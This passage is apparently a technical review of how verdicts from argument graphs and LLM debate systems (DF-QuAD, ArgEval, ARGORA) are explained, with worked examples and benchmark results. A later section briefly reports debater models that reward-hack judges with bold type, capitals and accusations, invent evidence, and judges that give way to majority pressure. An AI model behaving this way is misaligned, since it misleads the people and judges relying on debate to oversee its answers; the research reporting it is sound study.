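|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

At first, G gains more from R's attacks on its two attackers than it loses from R's direct attack, so M becomes weaker. As R gets stronger, those attackers have less strength left to remove, so the direct attack starts to have the larger effect and M rises again. M returns to 0.42 when R reaches about 0.72 and keeps rising. Yin and colleagues give an example of the opposite pattern under DF-QuAD, in which the topic argument first gains and then loses strength.

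This makes a simple threshold misleading. If N had a strength of 0.40, the town would keep the bridge open only if R had a base score between about 0.20 and 0.57. More doubt about the records would reverse the decision, and still more would restore it. The change of direction can also trap a search that takes small steps. If R starts at 0 and the search must raise M to 0.45 by changing R alone, every small increase in R lowers M, so the search stays at 0 even though any value above about 0.85 would succeed.

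### Putting the claims in a chosen order

CE-QArg can change any argument connected to the topic, including the topic itself. It may therefore explain that closure should have been less convincing to begin with, which is of little use to an opponent of closure. The strength change explanations of Kampik and colleagues avoid this by changing only arguments that the user has declared *mutable* to reach the desired order. An explanation's size is the sum of its changes to base scores.

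In the bridge debate, the desired order is N above M. The table shows the smallest change that produces this order under DF-QuAD for several choices of mutable arguments.

| Mutable | Change | Total |
|---|---|---|
| N | Raise N from 0.32 to 0.42 | 0.10 |
| M | Lower M from 0.50 to 0.38 | 0.12 |
| A | Lower A from 0.60 to 0.10 | 0.50 |
| A and B | Lower both to 0.33 | 0.44 |
| B | None is enough, since M keeps at least 0.34 | – |
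| G | None is enough, since M keeps at least 0.40 | – |

In the last row, even an inspection result with a base score of 1 would not keep the bridge open, because A and B together remove four fifths of its strength. Someone who wants to save the bridge would do better to address the replies or the case for N than the inspection evidence. The same thresholds can also measure how robust the verdict is.

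The two claims are tied at the values in the table, so N needs a slightly larger change to win. No smallest change exists, because one can always come closer to the tie. Kampik and colleagues therefore define an approximate version, in which an explanation's total change may exceed that of any other by at most a chosen margin ε. With A and B mutable and a margin of 0.1, lowering A alone qualifies, with a total change of 0.50 against 0.44. Many people would prefer this explanation because it names a single argument, but the sum of the changes does not take simplicity into account, which Kampik and colleagues leave to future work.

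They identify two situations in which no explanation exists. In the first, two claims are in the wrong order and no mutable argument has a path to either. In the second, two immutable claims have the same attackers and supporters, so any change to those arguments affects both claims alike, and the claim with the higher base score cannot fall behind. B and G in the bridge debate fit neither situation. Both have a path to M, but their influence is too small, and this can be discovered only by calculating it.

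Conversely, an explanation always exists if all the claims to be ordered are mutable and nothing attacks or supports them. One also exists if the claims are mutable, none of them can reach another, and changing the remaining mutable arguments can reduce all the claims' attackers and supporters to 0. In either case, one can choose base scores in the desired order.

For other cases, Kampik and colleagues use gradient descent, a search that repeatedly moves in the direction of fastest improvement. The program adds up how far the wrong claim is ahead in each pair of claims that is in the wrong order. It then slightly changes each mutable base score, measures the effect on the sum, and adjusts all the scores to reduce the sum. It stops when the sum reaches 0 or after 100 rounds. The sum does not include the size of the changes, so the program looks for any explanation rather than the smallest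 one. If it finds none, the user cannot tell whether one exists.

The test of the search used graphs built in layers, with every argument in one layer attacking or supporting every argument in the next. Base scores were drawn at random, each edge was equally likely to be an attack or a support, and the arguments in the last layer were the claims to be ordered. The test covered four structures, with 100 graphs each. The table shows how often the search produced the desired order under DF-QuAD.

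| Arguments per layer | Only first layer mutable | Only middle layers mutable | All mutable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 32, 16, 3 | 0% | 83% | 100% |
| 8, 32, 16, 8 | 0% | 33% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 3 | 3% | 87% | 100% |
| 8, 64, 16, 8, 8 | 0% | 24% | 99% |

An explanation always exists when everything can be changed, and after more rounds the program found the one it had missed. It also succeeded every time on a separate set of graphs the authors built to guarantee a solution. The middle column shows that ordering eight claims is much harder than ordering three.

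The near-total failure with only the first layer mutable is probably due to how DF-QuAD combines strengths. In the first structure, an argument in the third layer has 32 attackers and supporters, split about evenly. The attacking and supporting forces are both close to 1 and cancel out, so changes in the first layer hardly affect its strength. The results for other semantics fit this interpretation. Quadratic energy and the Euler-based semantics add strengths instead of multiplying them, and they raise the success rate for this structure to 35% and 14% respectively.

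In at least some of the other failures, the search probably missed an explanation that existed. Making the first layer mutable as well as the middle layers can only add explanations, yet the success rate in the last structure fell from 24% to 19%. Most debates are much smaller and sparser than these graphs, so the percentages are weak evidence of how often such a search would succeed on a real debate.

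A base score measures how credible an argument is, but someone may accept that the inspectors skipped the cables and still think this hardly matters. In *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation*, Yin, Potyka and colleagues (2025) address this disagreement by giving each edge a weight between 0 and 1, which multiplies the strength of the attacker or supporter, and then searching for weights that bring a topic argument to a desired strength. If all the weights in the bridge debate start at 1, lowering the weight of A's attack on G to about 0.17 makes M and N equally strong. This has the same effect on M as lowering A's base score to 0.10 but, like deleting an edge, it would not weaken any other attack by A.

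### Why the lead changed between rounds

In a debate with several rounds, people may want to know why the leading claim lost its lead. The alternative to compare with is then a real one, the graph from the previous round. Kampik, Čyras and Ruiz Alarcón (2024), in *Change in Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation*, start from two versions of a graph in which two claims are in a different order. They look for the arguments responsible among those that someone added, removed or altered, and they define three kinds of explanation:

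- A set of arguments is *sufficient* if the changes to these arguments alone would have altered the original order.
- A sufficient set is *counterfactual* if undoing its changes, while keeping all the others, restores the original order.
- A sufficient set is *necessary* if it shares at least one argument with every sufficient set and no smaller set meets these conditions.

In their main example, a trader weighs buying a commodity against selling it. For simplicity, an argument's strength is its base score plus the strengths of its supporters minus those of its attackers. At first, selling leads 4 to 2. Then a market condition that favours buying becomes stronger, and two new arguments appear. The first weakens the market condition and supports the second, which attacks selling. Buying now leads 2 to 0.

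The change in the market condition alone would have produced a tie at 3, and the new attack on selling alone would have put buying ahead by 2 to 1, so each is sufficient. Only the attack is also counterfactual, because removing it puts selling back ahead by 4 to 2, while undoing the change in the market condition leaves a tie at 1. The two together form the necessary explanation, since the order would not have changed without at least one of them.

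A tie counts as a change of order here, so a "sufficient" change may explain only why the leading claim lost its lead, not why its rival overtook it. This matters if the rules of a debate keep the existing decision in a tie.

A non-empty explanation provably exists exactly when the order has changed. The set of all arguments always qualifies as sufficient and counterfactual, because undoing every change restores the old graph. All changes to one argument count as a single change, so an explanation cannot separate a new base score from a new attack by the same argument. Undoing only some changes can create a cycle that neither version of the graph contained and leave strengths undefined, which can make an irrelevant argument look responsible. The analysis is therefore limited to graphs without cycles.

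Suppose the bridge meeting proceeds in two rounds. The first contains M, N and the inspection objection G, so N leads 0.32 to 0.10. In the second round, the engineers add A and B, and a technician attacks A by saying that she did check the cables (T, 0.5). M rises to 0.36 and takes the lead. The table shows the result that each combination of the new arguments would have produced.

| Added in the second round | M | Leader |
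|---|---|---|
| A | 0.34 | M |
| B | 0.30 | N |
| T | 0.10 | N |
| A and B | 0.42 | M |
| A and T | 0.22 | N |
| B and T | 0.30 | N |
| A, B and T | 0.36 | M |

A is sufficient by itself, every sufficient set contains it, and removing it from the second round puts N back in front. The smallest explanation of each kind is therefore A alone. But removing B from the second round also puts N back in front, because A alone is not enough to keep N out of the lead once the technician has spoken. B does not appear in any of these explanations because it would not have changed the lead by itself. Kampik and colleagues accept this consequence of their definition in an example where undoing one argument restores the old order, but that argument alone does not count as an explanation. A councillor who wants to know which contributions the new lead depended on should also delete the arguments one at a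 time from the second-round graph, which identifies both A and B.

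## Debate systems that compute their verdict from an argument graph

A language model's explanation of its own answer may leave out what led to the answer. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, cite findings that the step-by-step reasoning these models write has this flaw. Some debate systems avoid the problem in their final step by using a fixed formula to compute the verdict from an argument graph. If the town let DF-QuAD decide about the bridge, the decision would depend only on comparing M's 0.42 with N's 0.32. Deleting the point about the cables (A) and recomputing would show exactly what the system would have decided without A in its graph.

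This applies only to the calculation. A language model still writes the arguments and usually supplies the base scores, and it can make mistakes in both. The graph shows that a base score of 0.6 for A helped closure win, but not why the model assigned 0.6.

### Generating, scoring and combining arguments

Argumentative language models, which Freedman and colleagues introduced in 2025, are among the simplest systems of this kind. They check a single claim in three steps:

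1. A language model writes an argument for the claim and one against it, and may do the same for each of those arguments.
2. The model gives each argument a base score. According to Dejl and colleagues, simply asking for a number has worked better than more elaborate methods.
3. A graded semantics, DF-QuAD by default, computes the claim's final strength, which determines whether the system accepts the claim.

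Each argument can have at most one attacker and one supporter, so the points about the cables (A) and the gauge (B) could not both attack the inspection objection (G). With A alone the bridge would close, and with B alone it would stay open. The decision could therefore depend on which reply the model wrote, and deleting arguments from the finished graph would not reveal the missing reply.

Users who disagree with a verdict can change a base score or add an argument, and the system recomputes the verdict. The correction affects only that case, because the model writes a new graph for each case.

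### A correction that carries over to other cases

Dejl and colleagues' system, ArgEval, builds its graphs before any case arrives. They test it on treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model first extracts the treatment options from clinical guidelines. For each option, it then builds a general tree of arguments for and against recommending the treatment. Every argument has a base score and a condition that specifies which patients it applies to.

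The language model reads a patient's description and extracts the facts mentioned in the arguments' conditions. A program then removes every argument whose condition the patient does not meet, along with any replies to it, and DF-QuAD scores each treatment.

One example is an 85-year-old man with a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain. The tree for surgery contains these arguments:

| Argument | Role | Base score | Main condition |
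|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the whole tumour improves survival | Support | 0.80 | Safe removal is possible and the patient is in good general condition |
| Surgery is the standard first treatment | Support | 0.80 | Safe removal is possible |
| A biopsy should replace unsafe surgery | Attack | 0.88 | The tumour involves a critical structure, or the patient is in poor general condition |
| Trials show no survival benefit in elderly patients | Attack | 0.70 | The patient is 65 or older |

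Safe removal is impossible here, so neither support counts. The two attacks combine to 1 − 0.12 × 0.30 = 0.964. The root starts at 0.5, so surgery's final score is 0.5 × (1 − 0.964), or about 0.02.

The conditions can also be used to ask what-if questions about the patient. If the surgeons could remove the tumour safely and it involved no critical structure, the two supports would return and the argument for a biopsy would drop out. Surgery would then score 0.63 with these four arguments. A single fact can switch several arguments on or off together, as the inspector's log did for A and B. The answer describes what the system would recommend, which may differ from what would be best for the patient.

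Later cases reuse the same trees, so a correction can affect them too. Dejl and colleagues call a method *globally contestable* if users can correct an interpretable part of it because of one case and thereby improve its results on others. They demonstrate this with the same patient. One version of ArgEval initially gave both surgery and a long course of radiotherapy 0.51, just above the 0.50 for temozolomide, a chemotherapy drug. Neither surgery nor the long course suited him, so the researchers made two corrections:

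- For radiotherapy, they lowered the base scores of four supports from between 0.87 and 0.93 to 0.75, and raised those of two attacks from 0.85 and 0.80 to 0.97 and 0.90. The treatment fell to just under 0.50.
- For surgery, they rewrote the descriptions of two patient facts so that the language model would recognise that a tumour in the thalamus rules out safe removal. Surgery fell to 0.02.

Across all 360 patient descriptions in the test, the share of scores that matched the correct labels rose from 80.1% to 87.8%. Agreement between the system's ranking of treatments and the correct ranking rose from 0.965 to 0.978, where 1 is perfect.

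The improvement is real, but it was fairly easy to achieve on this test because a third of the descriptions place the tumour in the thalamus and another third in the brainstem, which the new wording also mentions. Dejl and colleagues report only the combined effect of the two corrections. The second correction changed the instructions to the language model instead of the graph, so recalculating the graph could not have predicted its effect.

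The radiotherapy scores are also an example of overdetermination in a working system. The four original supports have a combined force of 0.9999, against 0.97 for the attacks. The treatment's score stays above 0.5 if any one or two supports are deleted, and falls below 0.5 only when three are deleted.

The full test covers nine treatments, and its labels come from rules that an oncologist reviewed. The versions of ArgEval differ in tree depth, in whether the model also scores the root, and in whether it follows a template for medical arguments. The table shows how often the scores matched the labels with each of two language models, before any correction.

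| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Model asked directly | 87.8% | 86.3% |
| Argumentative language models, best version | 86.8% | 86.2% |
| ArgEval, best version | 84.9% | 88.2% |
| ArgEval, worst version | 44.3% | 62.8% |

The version that did best with Qwen3-30B reached only 70.1% with gpt-oss-20b, so good settings for one model may not suit another. The measure is also lenient, because the score ranges for "recommended", "maybe recommended" and "not recommended" overlap, and a score of 0.5 lies within all three. ArgEval therefore has no clear advantage in accuracy, but it generates less text because the language model only has to extract facts from each new case. Direct questioning generated at least 2.4 times as much text as any version of ArgEval.

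### How ARGORA holds a debate

ARGORA, the system of Jin and colleagues, lets several language models debate rival answers. One model, the *orchestrator*, restates the question as a task, lists the points to cover and gives each of the other models, the *experts*, a speciality. The debate then has four stages:

1. Each expert answers without seeing the other answers. Each answer becomes the root of its own tree.
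2. Every expert agrees or disagrees with each root and gives reasons, which become supports or attacks.
3. The experts review one another's reasons and again support or attack them.
4. The author of a reason may reply to the attacks on it. These replies are always attacks.

The experts first answer separately because research on human groups suggests that taking turns suppresses ideas and pulls people towards early answers. After the debate, the orchestrator scores each argument for relevance, evidence and logic, and averages the three to get the argument's base score. The orchestrator is instructed to give an adequate argument 0.5 and not to use 0 or 1, because Jin and colleagues found that language models tend to give extreme or generous scores. DF-QuAD then computes the arguments' strengths, and the system selects the root with the highest strength.

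The bridge debate fits this format well. M and N would be the roots of two trees, G would be a reason against M, and A and B would be other experts' reviews of G. But an argument that bears on several others would need a copy under each. For example, the remark that the inspection records are unreliable attacks G, A and B. Deleting one copy would leave the others in place, so no single deletion could show what would have happened if nobody had questioned the records.

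The program merges roots only if their wording is identical. If two trees argue for the same answer in different words, the program compares them separately instead of adding their strengths. An answer that one expert defends strongly can therefore beat an answer that two experts defend less well.

Below the roots, the program removes near-duplicates by converting each statement into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and comparing the lists. It removes a new argument if its similarity to any statement one level up, or to an argument already kept under the same parent, exceeds 0.7 out of a maximum of 1. If every candidate is too similar to the level above, it keeps the least similar one. Without this pruning, many versions of one point would push strengths towards 0 or 1, and deleting one version would change almost nothing. In a test on graduate-level science questions, a looser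 threshold improved accuracy slightly but took much longer. With no pruning, the debates became too long for the smaller language model to complete reliably.

### What a deletion can show

Jin and colleagues read an argument graph as a causal model, which depends on three conditions. The graph must be a tree. A fixed rule must compute each argument's strength from its own base score and the strengths of its direct attackers and supporters. Deleting an edge must leave all base scores and rules unchanged.

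ARGORA satisfies the first two conditions by design. The third assumes that nothing else in the debate changes. This is reasonable for the base scores, because the orchestrator scores each statement without looking at the other arguments. It is less realistic for the arguments themselves, because if one expert had not made a point, another might have made it instead, or the discussion might have taken another direction. Deleting an argument does not capture these effects because it does not rerun the debate.

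The *impact* of an argument on a root is the root's actual strength minus its strength after the deletion. It is positive if the argument strengthened the root and negative if the argument weakened it. In the bridge debate, deletions in M's tree do not affect N, so the impacts on M equal Yin and colleagues' scores for M's lead over N: 0.12 for A, 0.08 for B and −0.08 for G.

ARGORA explains the winner through three queries, each of which looks for the largest impact and ignores its sign:

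- The *most influential direct child* is the argument with the largest impact among those that attack or support the root directly. In the bridge debate this is G, the only candidate.
- The *most decisive argument chain* starts from the argument with the largest impact among those that received no reply, and follows the arrows to the root. Here it is A → G → M.
- The *most influential argument node* has the largest impact of all the arguments below the root. Here it is A.

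The name of the second query is misleading. The program deletes only the first edge of the chain, and in this example the chain passes through G, an argument against closure.

Jin and colleagues' abstract presents deletion as a way to identify which lines of reasoning were necessary, but these queries only rank arguments by influence. They return an answer no matter how secure the verdict is. If N had a strength of 0.20, M would still win after A was deleted, yet A would remain the most influential argument. The top-ranked argument may even be one against the winner. The queries also examine only the winner's tree, so they cannot show that the winner won because an expert discredited its strongest rival. A separate test, which looks for single deletions that change the winner, is closer to the but-for test.

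Deleting one edge at a time also misses overdetermination. If N's value is 0.29, for example, removing either reply alone leaves the decision unchanged, but removing both reverses it. Adding the two impacts would understate their combined effect, because 0.12 and 0.08 sum to 0.20, while the two deletions together lower M's value by 0.32. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that impacts are not additive and leave larger interventions to future work.

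Pruning solves this problem only for paraphrases. The points about the cables and the gauge are different reasons, so pruning would probably keep both. Pruning can also hide redundancy. Suppose two experts said that the inspectors skipped the cables, and the program kept only the first expert's version. Deleting that version from the graph would reverse the decision in the original bridge debate, where N has 0.32. But if the first expert had said nothing, the second expert's version would have entered the graph and the bridge would still have closed. The second version was a backup, as in preemption, but the finished graph doesn't include it.

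### When a judge disagrees with the graph

ARGORA's final answer can differ from the graph's winner. After the debate, the orchestrator also acts as a judge. It reads the candidate answers and a compressed transcript, but not the graph or its scores, and gives each answer a confidence score. The program scales the judge's scores and the graph's strengths so that each set adds up to 1. In the bridge debate, M's share of the graph's strengths is 0.42 / 0.74 = 0.57 and N's is 0.43. If the judge gave M 0.30 and N 0.70, it would favor N even though the graph favors M.

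The judge's choice replaces the graph's winner if three conditions hold:

1. The judge's share for its preferred answer is at least as large as the graph's share for its own winner. Here 0.70 exceeds 0.57.
2. Deleting a single edge would make the judge's preferred answer win in the graph. Only deleting A's attack on G does this, because it lowers M to 0.30.
3. The deletion brings the graph's shares closer to the judge's by enough to justify the disturbance it causes.

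For the third condition, the program measures the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two sets of shares, which is 0 when the sets are identical, and adds a penalty of 0.05 times the average change in strength across all arguments. With natural logarithms, deleting A's attack reduces the divergence from 0.037 to 0.018. The deletion also changes G by 0.24 and M by 0.12, an average of 0.072 over the five arguments, so the penalty is 0.0036. The total of about 0.021 is less than 0.037, and the bridge stays open.

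Nobody has found the point about the cables to be false. The program deleted that point's attack because this was the only single change that would make the graph agree with the judge. A full explanation of this verdict would have to include the judge's preference for N. The graph cannot show what the judge would have preferred if an argument had been missing from the transcript. The judge is also not a fully independent check, because the same model supplied the base scores.

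Overrides are rare. With the main model, the judge and the graph gave different answers to 136 of the 2,454 benchmark questions. Under the default settings, overrides corrected three answers and made one correct answer wrong. Without the first condition, they would have corrected 11 and made 19 wrong, so the condition prevents a net loss of accuracy.

Jin and colleagues also tried 280 combinations of benchmark, penalty weight and disturbance measure. Overrides did no net harm in 88% of them with the first condition and in 58% without it. These figures include many combinations in which no override changed whether an answer was correct. The researchers chose the default settings after seeing the results, so three corrections against one error are weak evidence that the override improves accuracy.

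### Results on seven benchmarks

The main tests used three experts and GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old when the paper appeared in January 2026. The seven benchmarks cover general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), medicine (MedQA), common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) and three kinds of reasoning about long stories (MuSR). The four baselines ran the same model once or took a vote of three runs, with either a plain or a step-by-step prompt. The table compares the best baseline with ARGORA under DF-QuAD, including overrides. The last two columns describe the graph's results before any override.

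| Benchmark | Questions | Strongest baseline | ARGORA | Corrected / spoiled by the graph | Correctness margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 500 | 61.8% | 63.6% | 20 / 11 | +0.041 |
| MedQA | 500 | 82.2% | 81.6% | 14 / 5 | +0.186 |
| TruthfulQA | 500 | 82.6% | 88.2% | 8 / 4 | +0.269 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 45.9% | 45.5% | 12 / 10 | +0.045 |
| MuSR, murder mysteries | 250 | 63.2% | 66.4% | 14 / 7 | +0.021 |
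| MuSR, object placement | 256 | 52.3% | 52.3% | 7 / 11 | +0.003 |
| MuSR, team allocation | 250 | 54.8% | 56.4% | 9 / 8 | −0.047 |

ARGORA leads on four benchmarks and ties on one. It trails by three questions on MedQA and by one on GPQA Diamond. ARGORA also has the advantage of using more computation, because a vote of three needs only three answers, while ARGORA's experts also write reasons, reviews and replies that the orchestrator must score. Jin and colleagues report higher accuracy under other semantics on some benchmarks, such as 48.0% on GPQA Diamond, but they used the correct answers to select the best semantics for each benchmark, which nobody could do in practice.

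One test of the graph's contribution compares its winner with the answer that had the highest base score. On the 635 questions where the experts disagreed, counting the other arguments changed 84 answers from wrong to right and 56 from right to wrong. *Net reversal efficiency* is the first count minus the second, divided by the number of disagreements. It ranges from 0.12 on the murder mysteries to −0.05 on object placement, where choosing the answer with the highest base score would have worked better. Under DF-QuAD, the surplus of corrections is statistically significant at the 5% level only on MedQA, one of the two benchmarks on which ARGORA trails.

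On TruthfulQA, ARGORA answers 28 more questions correctly than the strongest baseline, but the graph accounts for a net gain of only four. The rest must come from the experts' initial answers and the orchestrator's scores for them.

The *correctness margin* is the strength of the strongest correct answer minus that of the strongest wrong one, averaged over questions where the experts proposed both. It is well above zero on MedQA and TruthfulQA and close to zero on most of the others. It is negative on team allocation, where the strongest wrong answer was on average stronger than the strongest correct one.

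Jin and colleagues repeated five of the tests with GPT-5-mini and five experts. ARGORA beat the strongest baseline on three of them but trailed it on MMLU-Pro (79.4% against 82.1%) and team allocation (77.6% against 79.6%). The graph's effect also changed. On team allocation it now corrected 17 answers and spoiled three, while on GPQA Diamond it corrected nine and spoiled 14. Jin and colleagues suggest that a model must be able to keep track of a long story before disagreement among its copies becomes useful. This could explain the change on team allocation but not the one on GPQA Diamond. Because the results shifted so much between two models, they are a poor guide to what the graph would add with the much stronger models of late 2026.

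### Explaining a verdict on a fabricated report

Benchmark accuracy does not measure the quality of the explanations. Jin and colleagues examine explanation quality in a single case study, in which three experts based on the small model Qwen3-14B judged whether a report of a ransomware attack was genuine. The researchers had invented the report and planted inconsistencies in it. ARGORA correctly classified it as fabricated, while a single copy of Qwen3-14B and two larger models, GPT-OSS 120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro, classified it as real.

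The test did not include a genuine report, so a system that called every report fabricated would also have passed. One of ARGORA's reasons is also doubtful. The experts found it suspicious that the attackers made their public claim on the day the company finished restoring its systems. But the report gives no date for the restoration, and the 26-hour recovery time suggests that most of the work ended days earlier. An explanation can correctly show that an argument influenced the verdict even when the argument rests on a mistake.

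ARGORA's written explanation lists three main reasons and states that undermining any one of them would weaken the conclusion, while undermining several could reverse it. This describes an overdetermined verdict. The three queries cannot support the claim about undermining several reasons, because none of them deletes several arguments together.

These explanations have not been tested with readers. Jin and colleagues leave testing whether they improve understanding or trust to future work, and Dejl and colleagues also propose user studies for ArgEval.

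## Explaining a verdict from the debate transcript

Most debate systems have no graph to recompute, because the verdict comes from models that read the text of the debate. *AI Safety via Debate*, by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei (2018), proposed that AI systems argue against each other in front of a judge. *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026) explains that the judge uses the competing arguments to assess answers it may be unable to produce or check alone. Many current systems have no judge. The agents answer separately and revise their answers after reading one another's, and the majority answer becomes the verdict. Even ARGORA, which has a graph, lets a judge override it after reading a compressed transcript.

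There are strong reasons to explain such verdicts from the transcript. The judge or the agents read the transcript itself, while a graph drawn from it is an interpretation that may contain mistakes. The transcript also preserves the wording, the order and the qualifications. Suppose the engineer who raised the point about the cables (A) wrote that the inspectors had probably skipped some of them, and admitted she had seen only a summary of their report. In the graph, this becomes a single argument with a base score of 0.6, which does not show whether the doubt concerns her source or how many cables the inspectors missed.

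Features of a text that are not arguments can also sway a judge. When systems like those in *Debate Helps* train their debaters, rhetoric can become part of the strategy. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) describes a debater that learned to fill its rebuttals with bold type, capital letters and accusations. Chen, Niu and colleagues found invented evidence and overconfident claims in debates where each side tries to win (*When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, 2025). A graph of the claims would leave out formatting such as capital letters, even if that formatting decided the verdict.

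People can explain a verdict by reading the transcript, asking the judge for its reasons, or changing the transcript and running the system again. Reading shows which agent wrote what and when an agent changed position, but not why. An agent that adopts another agent's answer may have responded to that agent's argument, to the answer alone, or to being asked a second time. The judge's stated reasons may also be wrong. Only a rerun tests what would have happened without a message, so reruns are also the best check on the other two methods.

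### Removing a message and running the debate again

The simplest experiment is to delete one message, leave everything else in place and generate a new decision. In *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026) call this a matched rerun, and they either remove the message or shuffle its words. With the small model Qwen3-4B, 5.70% of messages turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 1.20% did the reverse.

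The other messages may still have been important, because deleting one message is a but-for test, which misses overdetermination in a transcript just as it does in a graph.

Anyone who deletes a message to test its effect must also decide whether to keep the later messages or have the debaters rewrite them. For example, the engineer who criticises the gauge (B) might begin by agreeing with her colleague about the cables. If the later messages are kept, the judge can guess the deleted point from her agreement, and the test understates that point's effect. If the debaters rewrite them, that clue disappears, but someone else may bring up the cables and the bridge may close anyway.

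Holding the later messages fixed measures what a message contributed directly to the decision, given everything else in the transcript. Regenerating them also takes in the replies that the message provoked and the substitutes that it made unnecessary. In the preemption graph, likewise, A was a cause of closure only when a backup argument was held at its actual label. A councillor who asks what would have happened without the point about the cables probably means the regenerated debate. But that debate may soon have little in common with the original, which makes it harder to attribute a change in the decision to a single message.

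The same transcript can also lead to different verdicts, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Suppose the judge decides to close the bridge in 70% of runs on the full transcript. Two of those runs will disagree 42% of the time, so a single reversal after a deletion is very weak evidence that the deletion caused it. If the deletion lowers the rate from 70% to 50%, a hundred runs of each version would measure the drop with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. With twenty runs of each, the margin would be about 30 points, which is larger than the drop.

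Researchers can switch off most of the randomness, but the result then covers only one exact wording of the prompt. Repeated runs also require much more computation. Testing every combination of G (the inspection objection), A and B takes eight calculations on the bridge graph. Testing them with a judge, at a hundred runs per combination, takes 800 decisions, and many more model calls if the debaters rewrite their messages each time.

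### When an agent changes its answer

An agent may also change its answer simply because someone asks again. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, therefore compared debate with a control condition called reflection. They used 2,400 questions about knowledge and reasoning, moral judgment, and safety. In each debate, three copies of one small open model answered separately and then revised their answers over three rounds. In reflection, the agents went through the same rounds without seeing one another's responses.

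To find out when a changed answer became predictable, the researchers stopped the agent after it had read the messages but before it had written any reasoning. They made it choose an option immediately and checked whether that choice matched the answer in its full response. The first two rows of the table show how often the two matched when the full response changed the agent's answer. The last row covers questions on which agents changed their answers in both conditions.

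| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match after debate | 65.4% | 52.4% | 48.5% |
| Match after reflection | 22.3% | 35.4% | 12.6% |
| Questions with a higher match rate in debate | 87% | 64% | 86% |

Roughly half to two thirds of the changes in debate were therefore predictable before the agent wrote any reasoning. An explanation that quotes the agent's reasons for changing its mind will often quote text written after the answer was largely settled. The reasons may still be true and useful, because the other 35% to 52% of changes were not yet predictable, and even a predictable answer might have changed if the agent had reasoned differently.

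One control makes the comparison with reflection harder to interpret. The researchers inserted text before Qwen's forced choice. With neutral filler, the match rates after debate and reflection differed by 47 points. With reasoning that Qwen had written for another question, the gap fell to less than 5 points, mainly because the rate after reflection rose to 48.0%, while the rate after debate was still 52.6%. The low figures for reflection may therefore be partly due to a habit of repeating the previous answer when forced to reply immediately.

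The arguments that agents read do matter. For cases where an agent disagreed with a peer, Batra and colleagues showed it only the peer's final answer, or only the peer's reasoning, and measured how its preference shifted:

```
preference = log p(peer's answer) − log p(own previous answer)
```

On Qwen, the answer alone raised this preference by 0.59, which multiplied the odds in favour of the peer's option by about 1.8. The reasoning alone raised it by 1.31, which multiplied the odds by about 3.7. Reasoning accounts for 69% of the sum of the two effects on Qwen and 60% on Gemma. These shares probably overstate the effect of the arguments, because the researchers removed only the final-answer line, and the remaining reasoning may still state the conclusion.

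The named author matters too. When the researchers presented a peer's text as the agent's own previous response, the preference for that text rose by 0.75 on Qwen, 1.09 on Llama and 1.30 on Gemma. Moving the text to another place in the prompt changed the preference by less than 0.04. A peer's stated track record also had more influence than its status in all three models, and a professor with a poor record was less persuasive than a peer with no description. If the bridge judge works the same way, the decision may depend on who made the point about the cables as well as on the point itself, which an argument graph that omits authors cannot show.

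### How much the reasons add to the votes

Reasons played a much smaller role in a second experiment. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion*, Shu (2026) had seven judge models from different providers decide whether pieces of code were correct. The models first judged alone and then reconsidered under several conditions. The table shows how often all seven agreed on the same 280 pieces of code.

| What the judges saw before reconsidering | Unanimous |
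|---|---|
| Nothing yet (first verdict) | 43.2% |
| Random verdicts with stock reasons | 78.2% |
| Only a request to look again | 83.6% |
| The other judges' real verdicts | 89.6% |
| The real verdicts with excerpts of the reasons | 93.9% |

Most of the agreement would have formed without any debate, and the reasons added only 4.3 points to the agreement reached from verdicts alone. A reader of the transcript could easily miss this, because 96.3% of the judges who changed their verdict in the full debate moved towards the majority they had just seen, which looks like persuasion. The pressure to conform is occasionally visible in the transcript, as when one judge who had correctly found a bug gave way, writing that "the majority of reviewers" had identified the code as correct.

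Shu's result is compatible with that of Batra and colleagues. Shu measured what reasons add for judges who already know six other verdicts, while Batra and colleagues tested answers and reasoning separately in cases of disagreement. Shu's judges also saw at most 400 characters of each peer's reasoning, and unanimity cannot rise above 100%. Reasons may therefore influence each agent's preference but rarely decide a vote when the majority is visible.

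Editing a message can separate the effect of its conclusion from that of its evidence better than deleting the message can. *When Upstream Messages Override Correct Answers* (2026) reports that when researchers reversed a message's conclusion but kept its evidence citations and format, the receiving model's answer followed the new conclusion. Changing only the final answer and one sentence had a statistically significant effect in four of nine tests, so the conclusion sometimes mattered even when the reasoning no longer supported it.

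### Tone and speaking order

A heated transcript may also hide how little the debate changed the debaters' answers. Qian asked committees of two or three models, including several from the GPT-5.6 family, to debate 50 opinion questions. Depending on the committee, the models reported strong agreement in 70.7% to 96.3% of replies when told to be friendly and in 9.5% to 19.3% when told to be hostile. Yet in every kind of committee, models chose the same option in their first and last answers in at least 92.2% of cases.

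Qian also ran an experiment that kept the earlier messages of a recorded debate and regenerated the rest from a chosen point. There, Qian privately instructed one model to oppose the message it was answering, and the other model then replied. The share of these replies that leaned towards disagreement rose from 25.7% to 76.0%, but the share that changed the chosen option rose only from 6.4% to 7.7%. The opposition did weaken one model's support for its earlier statement, from 6.76 to 5.54 on a seven-point scale. This change would not appear in an explanation of the verdict alone, and a reader who judged by the tone of the replies would probably overestimate it.

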